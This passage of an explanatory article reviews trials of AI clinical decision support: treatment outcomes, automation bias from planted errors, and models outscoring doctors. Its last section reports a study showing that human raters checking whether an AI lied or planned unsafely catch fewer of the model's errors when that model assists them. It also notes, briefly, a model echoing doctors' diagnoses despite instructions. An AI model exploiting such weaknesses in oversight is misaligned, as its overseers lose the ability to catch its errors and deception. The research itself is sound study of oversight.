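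Two patients died after visits in which AI Consult had raised red alerts. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the group without the tool and could not see the several alerts it raised. The other was an infant with low oxygen, whose clinician was in the group with the tool. The alerts recommended giving oxygen, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because the visit took place in the first month, when the pop-ups did not always appear.

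*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which was designed to measure patients' health and began four days after the first study ended. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients and followed up about 99% of them. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

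Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI Consult group and only 9% of the other. The trial gives no firm evidence of benefit, though it makes a large effect in either direction unlikely. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, and a smaller benefit would have been hard to detect with only about 100 failures in each group.

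A panel of Kenyan family doctors again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had AI Consult. But several concrete measures did not improve. Clinicians with the tool gave antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever, compared with 79% without it, and they newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5%. Both differences could be due to chance. These results strengthen the suspicion that the tool improved the records more than the care.

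Another reason may be how clinicians responded to the alerts. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and mostly or definitely appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought their response was unjustified in 72% of cases, so it must have faulted many of the partial responses. The trial had none of the added incentives that Penda had used to reduce unresolved alerts. Some clinicians in the comparison group had also probably used the tool a few weeks earlier, and may have kept what they had learned.

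Two weeks is also too short to show some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who used AI Consult and then heard a heart murmur in an infant. She believes she would otherwise have missed it, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the tool, the child might have gone home and seemed well for much longer than 14 days.

### Whose opinion comes first

AI Consult comments only after the clinician has written something. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that order matters. Seventy US doctors worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnoses with theirs and criticised both. Some saw the model's opinion first, and others recorded their own answers before seeing it.

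| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the model's opinion | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the model's opinion first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. Doctors who saw the model's opinion first did 8.9 points better (95% confidence interval 1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient.

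This result does not show that the model should normally answer first. The model scored higher than the doctors, so anything that made them rely on it more would raise their scores. In this trial, as mentioned earlier, the model also tended to repeat the diagnoses of doctors who had answered first, even though it was instructed to ignore them. A hospital would therefore have to withhold the doctor's diagnosis until the model had answered.

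An earlier trial had found almost no benefit from giving doctors an ordinary version of GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with the model scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it. Everett and colleagues attribute their better result to how their system structures the discussion. Their doctors were also more used to such tools. Only 8% had never tried generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

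### Wrong advice that looks right

The effect of bad advice is easier to measure when researchers plant it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT recommendation for each one. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

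Doctors who received only unaltered advice scored 84.9%, and those who received some planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. Half of the second group's recommendations contained errors, so the loss on those cases may have been nearly twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it did not measure how much worse the doctors did than they would have done alone. The planted errors lowered scores even though the doctors had taken a course and could choose whether to consult the model. Experience likewise did not fully protect radiologists from wrong suggestions.

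References can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them a model's answer with passages from the medical literature. The doctors judged whether the passages supported the model's answer and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

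In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the passages supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and questions where passages seem to support a wrong answer may be harder in other ways. Still, a careful doctor would check the references, and here doing so often led to the wrong conclusion.

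*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that radiologists did best when a model explained its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it listed possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors.

### When the model is usually right

The best models now outperform doctors on written cases by a wide margin. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared doctors, frontier language models and Doctorina, a specialised medical system, on 150 primary care cases. Scores run from 0 to 100.

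| | Choice of tests | Initial treatment | Cases with a poor or very poor verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus (Anthropic) | 90.3 | 86.6 | 4.7% |
| Doctorina | 89.4 | 83.7 | 5.3% |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 86.4 | 82.4 | 5.3% |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 80.5 | 73.2 | 6.7% |
| Gemini (Google) | 72.1 | 62.9 | 14.0% |
| Physicians | 66.9 | 61.2 | 20.7% |

Written cases favour models because someone has already collected the relevant facts. In a clinic, the doctor has to decide what to ask, examine the patient and notice how ill they look. But for judgments made from written facts, doctors can no longer assume that a model is wrong when its answer differs from theirs.

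Chanda and colleagues' results show how this changes the second look. Their published figures imply the following counts for the doctors' first answers:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 473 | 48 |
| **Doctor wrong** | 171 | 44 |

The model was right in 171 of the 219 disagreements, or 78%, compared with one in three in the invented example at the start. Following it every time would have given 87.5% accuracy, while the doctors reached 82.6% with its help. When they kept their own answer despite the model's suggestion, they were right 31 times but rejected a correct suggestion 61 times.

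*AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several trials, including the one by Everett and colleagues, and finds that doctors working with a model did not reliably do better than the model alone.

The doctors still had something to add, since choosing the correct answer whenever either the doctor or the model gave it would have scored 94%. But the useful task now is to find the model's answers that a doctor should overrule, rather than the doctor's decisions to send back. The best candidates are cases where the doctor knows something that isn't in the notes. Multiple-choice questions don't allow for such knowledge, so they probably understate what a doctor contributes in a clinic.

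If the model makes the first decision, people check it. They have to find the few mistakes of a system that is usually better than they are, even though its answers may be their main evidence.

### People who check an AI's work

AI safety researchers face the same problem when they ask people to judge whether an AI system has lied or planned something dangerous. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. The tasks included checking facts, spotting deception and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Three people rated each item, and the most common answer counted as the human answer.

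People were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. On 12.7% of items, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had given it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. This potential gain is large partly because the researchers left out tasks on which the models they tried scored 70% or more. But people also differed from the models more than the models differed from each other. Pairing Sonnet with Google's Gemini would have given at most 74.9%, so a second model could have corrected fewer of Sonnet's errors than a group of ordinary people could.

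The researchers then gave raters two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with short reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| | Without help | Three answers from Sonnet | Smaller questions from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
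| Items the same model got wrong | 36–37% | 20.6% | 21.8% |

Gemini's help raised raters' overall accuracy slightly, but with help from either model, raters corrected far fewer of that model's errors. For Sonnet, the number fell from about 500 to about 280. On unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's. Raters became more accurate on cases the model already got right, where a check is least useful.

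Offering alternatives did not solve the problem. In a test of spotting lies, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on its list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. In a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller questions itself, so people had little left to do.

Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so the help may not have caused the whole difference. The helping models could not search the web, while the scored models could on two of the eight sets of tasks. The raters were not professionals, and experts might have resisted bad advice better.

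Combining the answers afterwards worked no better. The researchers tried 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and pairing of people with models, using rules much like the deferral methods described earlier. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination in hindsight, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was more accurate. The rules depended on identifying when the model was likely to be wrong, and its stated confidence was only a moderate guide to that.

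Shi and colleagues suggest giving people evidence without the model's conclusion. They cite a fact-checking experiment in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results but not its verdict. AI Consult could similarly point to the abnormal pulse or the missing test and leave the clinician to decide what it means.
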